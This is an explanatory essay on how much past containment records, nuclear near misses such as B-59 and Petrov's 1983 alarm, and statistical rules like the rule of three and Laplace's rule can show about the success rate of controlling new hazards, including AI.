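If P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance of surviving it, the share of surviving planets with a catastrophe in their past is PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ). As Q approaches zero, so does this share, whatever P is. If nobody could survive the catastrophe, no surviving planet would have one in its past, and Ćirković and colleagues concluded that estimates of such risks based on the historical record deserve no confidence.

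If the anthropic shadow is real, our survival is no evidence about the risk of a nuclear war that would have killed everyone, because we could not have observed any other outcome. That would weaken the popular argument that the risk can't have been very high because the world got through the Cold War without a nuclear war.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas says he thinks the argument goes wrong by leaving out half of the evidence. He agrees that survivors will tend to have seen fewer eruptions than the true chance would suggest. But their survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and he shows that the two effects cancel out.

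To check this, suppose people look back on 11 periods and find one eruption, which they survived. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption is 50 percent per period or one in eleven, the observed frequency. As before, each eruption leaves survivors only 10 percent of the time.

1. The chance of surviving all 11 periods is 0.14 percent at the higher eruption rate and 39 percent at the lower one. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by about 281 to 1.
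2. Among survivors, the chance of having seen exactly one eruption is 39 percent at the higher rate and 10 percent at the lower one. This favours the higher rate by about 3.9 to 1.
3. Together, the evidence favours the lower rate by 281 ÷ 3.9, or about 72 to 1.

Someone who ignored survival and just counted one eruption in 11 periods would also get 72 to 1. The chance of surviving that eruption was 10 percent on either hypothesis, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The original argument uses the second step but leaves out the first.

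Thomas also considers why the anthropic shadow seems so convincing. Someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes will catch only large fish, and learns nothing about how many small ones are in the pond. Our history seems similar, since we could never have observed a fatal eruption in our own past. But if the net's maker designed it to catch every fish in that particular pond, the large holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish. So what we see can still be evidence even if we could not have seen anything else.

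Thomas's diet example is closer to the problem of choosing cases. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet will find that none of them died of a heart attack before the age of 100, which is no evidence about the diet. If the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all ten had reached 100, that would be impressive. Thomas argues that we are not like someone who went looking for a surviving planet. To show this, he imagines a Martian who knows everything that people on Earth know, but whose own life was never at risk from eruptions there. She can obviously treat Earth's long survival as evidence that eruptions there are rare. People on Earth have the same evidence, so they should draw the same conclusion.

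Toby Crisford makes a similar objection with two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger on himself and survives. If survivors could learn nothing from surviving, he should not care which gun he uses for a second round. But players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, compared with about one time in 1,000 for players who switch. Surviving the first round is therefore evidence about which gun a player holds.

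*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* applies the same reasoning to the Cold War, comparing a world in which a cold war had a 99 percent chance of causing extinction with one in which the chance was 10 percent. Survival was 90 times as likely in the second world, so our survival favours the lower risk by 90 to 1. The two main theories of how to reason from one's own existence agree on this. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were a random observer from our world, and under the self-indication assumption, we also give more weight to worlds with more observers.

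Philosophers have not settled whether our existence can count as evidence. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026), which concerns quantum physics, concedes that the standard reply is partly right, because we could never have found ourselves in a lifeless world, but its own argument depends on rejecting the strongest version of that reply. Crisford also found that the anthropic shadow returns if there are many inhabited planets and we compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history. But nobody has given a good reason for choosing such a narrow group, and with a wider one the effect disappears or becomes a different puzzle.

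Thomas and Crisford seem to have the better argument, so we can treat survival as ordinary evidence, though it is often weak. The 90 to 1 result depends on comparing a 10 percent risk of extinction with near-certain extinction. If we compare 10 percent with 1 percent instead, survival favours the lower risk by only 99 to 90, or 1.1 to 1. Getting through the Cold War shows that extinction was not nearly inevitable, but it barely helps us decide whether the risk was worrying or small. We can learn more about that from near misses.

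A clean record also gives an observed failure rate of zero, which is nearly always lower than the true probability of failure. This is so whether or not a failure could cause extinction. For example, a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row probably still has some chance of landing heads.

The anthropic shadow, even if it were real, would matter little for the attempts counted so far. When the malaria campaign failed or a state acquired nuclear weapons, billions of people were still alive to notice. These failures were forgotten simply because people stopped talking about them.

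### Choosing cases before knowing how they ended

Anyone who wants to cite past cases can avoid most of these problems by taking three steps:

1. Define the class before looking at the outcomes. Write down which hazards and years it covers, and what counts as an attempt and as a success. A class might be every weapon since 1945 that a government funded and an official body formally proposed to stop. The hydrogen bomb then goes in as a failure, and the Soviet computer network stays out.
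2. Search for failures and unbuilt technologies as hard as for famous successes. The best sources record how attempts began, such as budgets, committee minutes and the resolutions of international bodies, because a project appears in them whether or not it worked.
3. Ask how each case came to your attention, and whether you would have heard of it if it had ended differently. If you would have heard either way, treat it like a random draw. If you know about it only because it succeeded, or only because it failed, it should hardly change your estimate.

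Bleek's count of nuclear programmes does the second step well, because it starts from states that explored the bomb rather than those that built it. AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing, then picks a promising example to study. That is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it can't show how often it succeeds.

Of the counts so far, the one for disease eradication has the least selection bias. A global campaign needs public commitments from many governments, so researchers are unlikely to have missed one, and we can keep the figure of two successes in eight attempts. The arms control estimate is much less certain because the table leaves out objections that governments overruled and weapons that officials dropped before anyone proposed a treaty. Until someone counts both groups, the best estimate of the success rate is still roughly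 half, but the true rate could easily be a third or two-thirds.

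## Separating control from luck

A man who drives home drunk every Friday for a year and never hits anything has as clean a record as a sober driver, but nobody would conclude that he drives safely. A count of containment successes can mislead in the same way. Even if it included every forgotten failure, it would still count successes that came from luck together with those that came from people's efforts.

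The most important case to check is that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although the United States and the Soviet Union kept thousands of them ready for decades. Most people credit deterrence, the fear of retaliation that keeps governments from attacking. That fear can discourage a leader from starting a war, but it offers much less protection against an officer who wrongly believes that the war has already begun.

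A **near miss** is an event in which people escaped disaster at least partly by chance. Near misses are the best evidence here because they show what kept an error from becoming a catastrophe.

### The submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet submarines set out for Cuba, each carrying at least one nuclear torpedo. The American navy was blockading the island and used practice depth charges to signal submarines to surface. Washington had told Moscow about the signal, but nobody told the submarine commanders.

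One of the submarines, B-59, surfaced on the night of 27 October to charge its batteries. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was on board. He recalled that American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, shone searchlights at it and fired more than 300 cannon shells, and that the lights blinded the captain, Valentin Savitsky (National Security Archive, 2022).

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, later said that Savitsky thought war had started. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get below at once. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the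 torpedo.

*Too Close for Comfort*, a review by Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) for the think tank Chatham House, gives an older version of the story. In it, Savitsky was still under water and out of touch with Moscow, and Arkhipov persuaded him to wait for instructions. Firing the torpedo required the agreement of three senior officers on B-59, but only two on the other submarines.

The two versions support different conclusions about control. If Arkhipov withheld an agreement that the rules required, a safeguard worked. If a blocked stairway gave him time to take a second look at the planes, the outcome depended largely on chance, though the other officers might still have refused a few minutes later. We probably can't determine which version is right, because Arkhipov was the only eyewitness on the tower to describe the events in public, and he avoided discussing the nuclear torpedo.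 The others who described Savitsky's order had not witnessed the exchange.

### False alarms in Colorado and near Moscow

On 9 November 1979 the computers at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a Soviet nuclear strike. Someone had left an exercise tape in the system. Senator Charles Percy, who was there, recalled that people panicked and that about six minutes felt like hours. Staff then checked an Air Force radar system, which confirmed the alarm was false.

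In 1980 NORAD tightened its rules on evidence of an attack, but on 3 June a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, got a call in the night reporting 220 Soviet missiles, then a second call correcting the number to 2,200. He was a minute away from phoning President Carter when he learned in a third call that no other warning system had detected anything. Lewis and colleagues date these calls to the 1980 alarm in one passage and to the 1979 alarm in another. In both alarms a separate source of data exposed the error, as it was meant to.

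The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 is harder to classify. Stanislav Petrov was covering another officer's shift at the control centre for early-warning satellites when the system reported five American missiles. His instructions were to pass the warning up at once, because Soviet leaders would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. Petrov doubted that the Americans would start a war with five missiles, and the system could not detect the missiles' trails. He reported a false alarm without being certain, and nobody could know that he was right for another 15 to 20 minutes. He later suggested that the satellite had probably picked up reflected sunlight.

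Petrov had a scientific background that most operators lacked, so it was lucky that he was on duty that night. But we don't know that a more obedient officer would have started a war. His superiors would also have seen that the system reported only five missiles, and one of them might have concluded, as Petrov did, that the alarm was false.

### Thirteen close calls

Lewis and colleagues examine 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002, including these four. They conclude that the chance of inadvertent use of nuclear weapons was higher than widely believed, and that individuals, often disobeying protocol, "on several occasions saved the day".

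Their list probably includes some incidents that don't belong and misses others that do. It includes the British bombers that went on high alert during the Cuban missile crisis, and a 1973 meeting at which Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, reportedly proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, and a leader's deliberate decision hardly counts as a lucky escape. Governments also keep most such incidents secret, so the states that disclose the most look the most dangerous. The list has no Chinese or North Korean cases, and Lewis and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign of safety.

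Surviving all 13 incidents, like surviving the Cold War as a whole, is weak evidence of safety. If each incident had a 5 percent chance of ending in nuclear use, the chance of surviving all of them would still be about 51 percent (0.95¹³). If the risk were 1 percent each, it would be about 88 percent. These figures are only illustrations, since the incidents were not equally dangerous, but they show why we need to look at how each one ended.

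### Reliable organisations or normal accidents

Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, tested two theories about such organisations in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. According to high reliability theory, an organisation can run a dangerous technology with almost no serious accidents if its leaders put safety first and it has backups for people and equipment, trains constantly, and learns from its mistakes. Its proponents often cite aircraft carriers and air traffic control as examples.

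The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. He argued that serious accidents are "normal" in some systems, meaning rare but inevitable. In these systems, small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and each fault leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Backups can make this worse by adding more parts that interact.

American nuclear forces were a hard test for Perrow's theory because they had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful. Their record looked excellent, but Sagan found many dangerous incidents in it, some of which began with a safety measure. In October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

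Two days later an American spy plane strayed over Soviet territory, and Soviet fighters chased it. The Americans sent two fighters to escort it home. Because of the heightened alert, these carried nuclear missiles instead of conventional ones. Each pilot flew alone, and Sagan found that the pilot's discipline was the only remaining control on the missiles' use. The spy plane ran out of fuel but glided clear of Soviet airspace.

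Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. One weakness of the theory is that it doesn't predict when the accident will happen, so a long run without one does little to refute it. High reliability theory is easier to refute because it predicts that the run will continue.

Its defenders can also reply that we should expect near misses when safeguards work. Every large organisation makes errors, and backups exist to catch them. They would say that a long record of caught errors is better explained by working backups than by repeated luck.

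The Penkovsky warning of November 1962 supports this reply. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for Britain and the United States, had a telephone code for an imminent Soviet attack: two calls, a minute apart, with three short breaths each time. After his arrest, both his British and his American contacts received the signal. The British officer guessed correctly that the Soviets had broken the code, and he did not tell London, although his instructions required it. The American contact reported the signal, and his superiors made further checks. Following the procedure did not lead to war either. Petrov's superiors might have been just as careful, although they would have had only minutes.

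One kind of evidence that could help us decide between the two theories is how far errors usually get. Suppose an organisation has three independent barriers, and each stops 90 percent of the errors that reach it. Of 1,000 errors, the first barrier stops 900, the second stops 90, the third stops 9, and one gets through. If the second and third barriers stop only half of what reaches them, they stop 50 and 25, and 25 get through. In a healthy system, then, far fewer errors should reach the last barrier than are caught earlier. To check this, we would need a count of all errors, including the trivial ones that rarely get written about.

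It also matters whether the barriers fail together. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. The weapons were missing for 36 hours. The crew that entered the storage facility had not checked the missiles properly. Three other groups were then each required to check them, and none did. If each of these three checks independently missed one error in a hundred, all three would miss only one in a million. It is far more likely that people on the base had got used to skipping them.

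The third kind of evidence is whether organisations learn from their mistakes. NORAD changed its rules after the 1979 alarm, as high reliability theory predicts, although the next false alarm came from a different fault. The evidence from Minot favours Perrow, since investigators had already found similar carelessness in the Air Force at least four times. The B-59 case is worse still, because the navy couldn't correct an error that its officers hid from it. The submarine commanders left the incident out of the report they drafted for their superiors and tried to keep it quiet for almost 40 years.

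### Why people trust a clean record

Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, connects overconfidence about nuclear crises to three failures to learn from them. He also challenges the common assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. He studies how the French experienced and later interpreted the Cuban missile crisis, because some sources of overconfidence are especially acute in the French case. If fear is not automatic, leaders can go through a dangerous crisis without feeling the danger, and may later remember it as proof that they can manage the next one.

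The Chatham House review, which Pelopidas co-wrote, gives more concrete reasons why people learn so little:

- **Blame.** Nuclear organisations tend to treat safety as a matter of culture and blame individuals, so they overlook faults in the system itself.
- **Secrecy.** Governments classify the records, and the people responsible for an error have little reason to discuss it.
- **Memory.** People judge from what they know and rarely consider what they don't, and they forget near misses because nothing happened.

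Professional experience does not seem to prevent overconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that they were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, or accepting false claims as true. That is worrying in anyone who has to judge a missile warning. However, two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

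Nuclear crises are also hard to learn from. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* points out that weather forecasters predict rain well because they make many forecasts and quickly find out whether they were right. They do worse with rare events such as hurricanes, and leaders get even less practice at judging the risk of nuclear war.

Experiments on near misses suggest that people can learn the wrong lesson from them. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure.

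In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley had participants operate a simulated Mars rover and decide whether to risk damaging its wheels by driving. Everyone saw data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group felt safer and was more likely to drive.

Feeling safer after a near miss is sometimes reasonable. Suppose we think the chance of failure in each storm is either 10 or 40 percent, with equal probability, so our estimate is 25 percent. If the rover then survives three storms, the lower figure becomes about 3.4 times as likely as the higher one, and our estimate should fall to about 17 percent. But if we already know the chance is 40 percent, surviving three storms should not change our estimate. And if the rover survives the third storm with a wheel hanging by one bolt, we should probably raise our estimate.

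NASA made this mistake with the space shuttle. Foam regularly broke off during launch and struck the shuttles, and engineers and managers seem to have worried less about it with each safe return. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts.

The effect also appears with more familiar hazards. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) argue that information about past near misses can make people underestimate the danger of a storm and take fewer precautions.

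*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of experience with the hazard. For example, people are more likely to stay home during the next hurricane if they remember that the last one missed their house than if they remember that it dropped a tree where their children usually sleep.

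These experiments mostly used imagined, low-stakes situations, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for how strongly it would influence a general or a president. But they give us good reason to look at how a success came about before being reassured by it.

### Scoring a success

Three questions help to separate control from luck in any particular case:

1. Which barriers failed, and which one held?
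2. Did anyone design that barrier to stop this kind of error?
3. What would have followed if one chance event had gone the other way?

A case counts as control if a designed barrier held and the outcome did not depend on a single chance event. It counts as luck if a different chance event would have removed the last thing standing in the way. Many cases fall somewhere in between. Here is how seven of the incidents come out:

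| Incident | What stopped it | Designed for this? | If chance had gone otherwise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli proposal, 1973 | The prime minister refused | Yes | Probably no change | Control |
| NORAD, 1979 | A separate radar system | Yes | A longer alarm, perhaps reaching the president | Mostly control |
| NORAD, 1980 | Other warning systems saw nothing | Yes | The president gets a false report, soon corrected | Mostly control |
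| Penkovsky warning, 1962 | One officer's guess, and checks by the other's superiors | Partly | Probably more checks | Mostly control |
| Petrov, 1983 | An officer's judgement, against protocol | Partly | Leaders have minutes to judge a reported attack | Mixed |
| Nuclear-armed fighters over Alaska, 1962 | The spy plane glided clear | No | A pilot with nuclear missiles meets Soviet fighters | Mostly luck |
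| B-59, 1962 | A blocked stairway and Arkhipov's second look | Mostly no | The order goes below, and other officers must refuse it | Mostly luck |

The scores in the last column are judgements, and a new document could change several of them. For instance, if the older account of B-59 is right, that case moves up to "mixed". Even a score of "mostly luck" doesn't mean that nuclear war would have followed without the luck. Savitsky's torpedo might have failed, or Kennedy might have held back after losing a ship.

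Still, safeguards scored best against false alarms at headquarters, where staff could compare data from different sources, and worst during a crisis, when a tired or frightened person far from headquarters had a nuclear weapon and little information. The absence of nuclear war is therefore real evidence that people can build systems that catch errors, but much weaker evidence that those systems would get us through another crisis like the one in 1962.

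The eradication of smallpox does far better on the same three questions. Vaccination and the search for cases were barriers designed to stop the virus, and they worked thousands of times in dozens of countries, a record that no single stroke of luck could have produced. When one team missed an outbreak, another could find it a few weeks later, so a single piece of bad luck was unlikely to prevent eradication.

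## What a handful of cases can show in numbers

The eradication of smallpox owed little to luck, but it is only one case. Doctors and engineers often have to judge safety from a short record, and statisticians have given them simple formulas for doing so. We can use those formulas to estimate how much we could learn from a few containment successes under ideal conditions. Real containment attempts don't meet some of the formulas' assumptions, so the answers are even less certain.

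### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Suppose people have tried to contain a hazard n times without a failure. If every attempt has the same chance f of failing, and the attempts are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − f)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any failure rate that would give the record less than a 5 percent chance. The highest rate left is the 95 percent upper bound:

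upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this formula for small medical trials. One of their examples is the cancer drug cisplatin, which can cause permanent hearing loss in up to 31 percent of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, we can be 90 percent confident that the treatment brings the rate below 31 percent. We would need nine patients for 95 percent confidence.

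With many trials the bound comes very close to 3/n, so doctors call it the **rule of three**. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who report no complications, as long as they have operated on more than 30 patients. For shorter records the exact formula is better:

| Successes without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Rule of three |
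|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Useless |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

Three containment successes with no failures can't rule out a failure rate of nearly two in three. Even if we treat each of the 81 years since anyone used a nuclear weapon in war as a separate trial, that record only rules out a risk above about 3.6 percent a year.

The space shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger broke up in January 1986. NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at 1 in 100,000, and its engineers at about 1 in 100. A later NASA study, described in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), estimated the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. If those estimates are right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was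 about 7 percent. After 24 safe flights, the formula gives an upper bound of 12 percent on the risk per flight, so it would not have ruled out a risk as high as the study estimated. NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights to support the managers' figure.

A clean record, like surviving the Cold War, can rule out high failure rates but does little to distinguish between low ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for safety tests in which a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts. That result favours a harm rate of 0.5 percent over one of 1 percent by about 14 to 1, but favours 0.05 percent over 0.1 percent by only 1.3 to 1. Three containment successes favour a failure rate of 5 percent over one of 50 percent by about 7 to 1, but over one of 10 percent by only 1.2 to 1.

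The formula also holds only if we would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study with no recorded harm to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for it. If each failure has a 50 percent chance of being discovered, the upper bound doubles, so ten attempts with no known failure would allow a failure rate of up to 52 percent instead of 26. The risk of missing failures matters most for secret weapons programmes, like the Soviet biological one that outsiders took years to uncover.

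We also need to know n, the number of tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which audits the test results that AI developers publish, points out that nobody can interpret a reported rate of 0 percent without n.

### Turning a record into an estimate

The upper bound is close to a worst case. Decision-makers usually also want a best estimate, and the observed failure rate is a poor one when the record is short. After three successes and no failures, that rate is zero, but three successes don't show that failure is impossible.

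The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed an estimate that avoids this. According to his **rule of succession**, after s successes in n attempts, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After three successes in three attempts, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at 4/5, or 80 percent. After two successes in six, the record of the finished eradication campaigns, it gives 3/8, or 37.5 percent. The rule assumes that before seeing any cases, we thought every success rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely.

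Laplace used his rule of succession to calculate that, if the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, the odds would be about 1.8 million to 1 in favor of its rising tomorrow. He added that someone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident than that. Similarly, we expect smallpox to stay gone from the wild because it had no animal host, and the count of past campaigns adds very little to that confidence.

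The rule gives a single number, but we also want to know how uncertain it is. The **beta distribution** describes how plausible each possible success rate is. It has two parameters, a and b, and the plausibility of a success rate p is proportional to:

pᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

The mean of a beta distribution with parameters a and b is a ÷ (a + b). When a and b are both 1, every success rate p is equally plausible. To update the distribution after n trials, we add the number of successes, s, to a and the number of failures, n − s, to b. This works because the chance of seeing those results is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ, so multiplying the distribution by it raises the exponents of p and 1 − p by s and n − s.

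For the six finished eradication campaigns, a becomes 3 and b becomes 5. The mean is 0.375, the same as Laplace's rule gives, and the middle 90 percent of the distribution runs from about 0.13 to 0.66. This record is therefore consistent with a success rate as low as one in seven or as high as three in five.

The more familiar textbook method takes the observed rate and adds a margin of error on each side. For two successes in six, it gives a 95 percent interval from −4 to 71 percent, even though a success rate can't be negative. For three successes in three, it gives a margin of zero, as if we were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested several methods on simulated data with between 3 and 100 trials. Even with 100 trials, the textbook method's 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. Intervals from the beta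 distribution did well even with very few trials.

### How the answer depends on the prior

What someone believes before seeing the evidence is called a prior. Laplace's flat prior, in which all rates are equally plausible, is only one choice. A beta prior with parameters a and b is equivalent to having already seen a successes in a + b attempts. Five people who start from different priors would draw these conclusions from two successes in six:

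| Prior | Parameters | Estimate afterwards | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight of its own | 0 and 0 | 33% | 8% to 66% |
| Jeffreys, another common neutral choice | 0.5 and 0.5 | 36% | 10% to 66% |
| Flat | 1 and 1 | 38% | 13% to 66% |
| Sceptic who expects 10% | 1 and 9 | 19% | 6% to 36% |
| Optimist who expects 90% | 9 and 1 | 69% | 49% to 86% |

The three neutral priors give similar answers. But the sceptic and the optimist still disagree strongly after seeing the same six campaigns, and their intervals don't overlap. Each started with a prior equivalent to ten cases, so six are too few to settle the disagreement.

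Even neutral priors give different estimates of the failure rate when a record has no failures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) shows that after ten trials without a failure, the choice of neutral prior can put the upper bound anywhere from nearly zero to 24 percent. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) finds that only two of the common neutral priors, including the flat prior, agree with the rule of three. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) proposes 2/(5n) as a best estimate of the failure rate, where n is the number of trials. After ten trials without a failure, that estimate is 4 percent, while Laplace's rule gives 8 percent.

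Winkler and colleagues recommend using a prior based on real knowledge. In their example, an old dye for X-ray images causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye has caused none in 167. According to the rule of three, the new dye's risk could be as high as 1.8 percent, 12 times the old one's. But doctors have good reason to expect the two dyes to be similar, and a prior based on that expectation lowers the upper bound to 0.11 percent.

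We have no equivalent of the old dye for a new kind of hazard. An equivalent would require thousands of earlier attempts to contain something known to be similar, and people disagree about whether any past hazard is similar enough to AI. Anyone who uses a confident prior about containment should therefore explain where it came from.

### Why the cases are not draws from one urn

All these formulas treat the cases as independent and equally likely to succeed. Containment attempts differ from this in at least two ways.

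They differ in kind. Here are three of the earlier counts, with estimates from a flat prior:

| Record | Successes | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished eradication campaigns | 2 of 6 | 38% | 13% to 66% |
| Nuclear weapons programmes, without the six states armed before 1970 | 7 of 11 | 62% | 39% to 82% |
| Arms control attempts, with the corrected ratings | 20 of 44 | 46% | 34% to 58% |
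| All three together | 29 of 61 | 48% | 37% to 58% |

The pooled interval is the narrowest, but it applies only to the average success rate for this particular mix of hazards, so we can't use it to infer the rate for a fourth kind. If 48 percent of an airline's flights to Oslo, Rome and Cairo are on time, a new route to Lima might do much better or much worse.

Bowyer and colleagues designed a model for reading tests with several questions about each passage, and it also fits this problem. Each passage has its own success rate, and these rates vary around an overall average. Suppose we knew that containment succeeds half the time on average across all kinds of hazards, but that the rate for each kind follows a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2. The middle 90 percent of kinds would then have success rates between 14 and 86 percent. Collecting more cases of the kinds we have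 already seen would not narrow this range.

The cases also share causes. The World Health Organization was behind three of the six finished eradication campaigns, and Henderson thought that the failure of the malaria campaign had helped the smallpox campaign. The CIA expected Sweden's decision about whether to build a nuclear bomb to depend on how many other countries built one. Two rows of the table draw on the same nuclear history. Anthropologists call this dependence between cases Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1888 about comparisons between cultures. Twelve villages that all copied a custom from one neighbour are closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve.

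One way to allow for this is to work out how many independent cases would carry the same information. If r is the average correlation between the outcomes of any two cases, the effective number is:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the outcomes of the six eradication campaigns have a correlation of 0.2, they provide only as much information as three independent campaigns. Counting them as one success in three widens the interval for the success rate from 13–66 percent to 10–75 percent. A much smaller correlation can weaken a longer list. If the correlation is 0.07, the 44 arms control attempts provide only as much information as 11 independent ones, and their interval widens from 34–58 percent to about 25–68 percent. Nobody has measured these correlations, so the figures are only illustrations.

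Researchers who test AI systems face the same choice about what to count. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false alarms across 20 components, which puts an upper bound of 13.9 percent on the false-alarm rate. Counting each component separately under different operating conditions gives 54 checks and lowers the bound to 5.4 percent. The paper sensibly bases its safety verdict on the 20 components and reports the 54 checks only as description, since repeated checks of the same component may well share a fault.

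The past record, then, seems compatible with any success rate from perhaps 10 to 85 percent for a new kind of hazard. Most people in this debate hold views that fall within that range. The record does count against anyone who claims to know from history alone that containment nearly always works or hardly ever does.

### When control has to work every time

A high success rate can still be bad news if people have to succeed repeatedly. With a chance p of success in each of k independent episodes, the chance of succeeding every time is pᵏ. If p is 90 percent, ten episodes give 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent:

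| Success rate per episode | All of 10 succeed | All of 50 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A 90 percent chance of getting through ten episodes requires about a 99 percent chance of success in each. To show with 95 percent confidence that a method is that reliable, we would need 299 successes without a failure, and no containment record is close to that long.

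*Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* likewise argues that even a very low yearly chance of nuclear war, if it never falls, makes war nearly certain over enough years. At 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one war is about 50 percent over 70 years and 95 percent over 300.

After ten clean successes, the chance of ten more in a row is 11/21, or 52 percent, averaging over the whole beta distribution from a flat prior. It would be a mistake to use the worst-case bound instead. The lowest success rate not ruled out is 74 percent, which gives only a 5 percent chance of ten more successes, but most of the plausible rates are higher. Quigley and colleagues warn that combining several worst-case figures in this way makes the result more pessimistic than the 5 percent standard intends.

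Winkler and colleagues show that a bound that looks cautious can err in the dangerous direction. They describe a newborn, Casey, who was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. By the rule of three, false positives could be as common as 1 in 4,300. Using that figure made a false alarm look more likely and put the chance that Casey was ill at only 1.8 percent, compared with 5.3 percent under their full estimate. Similarly, a government that assumes the worst about a treaty might abandon one that would probably have worked.

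Shared causes change this calculation too, and here they can help. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) give an example with two steps that both succeed or both fail because of one hidden factor. If each step succeeds with probability r, the chance that both succeed is r, not r². If one such factor decided all ten of our episodes, the chance of ten successes would be 90 percent instead of 35 percent. The expected number of failures would still be one in ten, but they would come together, with a 10 percent chance that control fails in all ten episodes.

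### Recoverable failures and learning

The figure of 35 percent holds only if every failure is final, and many of the failures counted so far were not. After the malaria campaign failed, people could keep treating patients and try again. If people can recover from a share c of failures, the chance of avoiding lasting harm in one episode rises from p to p + (1 − p) × c. If p is 90 percent and people can recover from half of all failures, that chance is 95 percent for one episode and 60 percent for ten. If they can recover from nine failures in ten, the chance for ten episodes is 90 percent.

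Sometimes people only need to succeed once. If each campaign to eradicate a disease has a 37.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of three independent campaigns succeeds is 1 − 0.625³, or 76 percent. This is probably too optimistic, since a disease that was hard to eradicate the first time will usually be hard to eradicate the second time.

Recovery also depends on how much progress survives a blocked attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an AI agent that must complete four steps to carry out a dangerous task. Testers let it try each step ten times, and it fails every time. To be 97.5 percent confident that its chance of completing the task stays below 1 percent, they can allow it 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends it back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. A state that has to suspend a nuclear weapons programme is closer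 to the second case, because it keeps its engineers and what they have learned.

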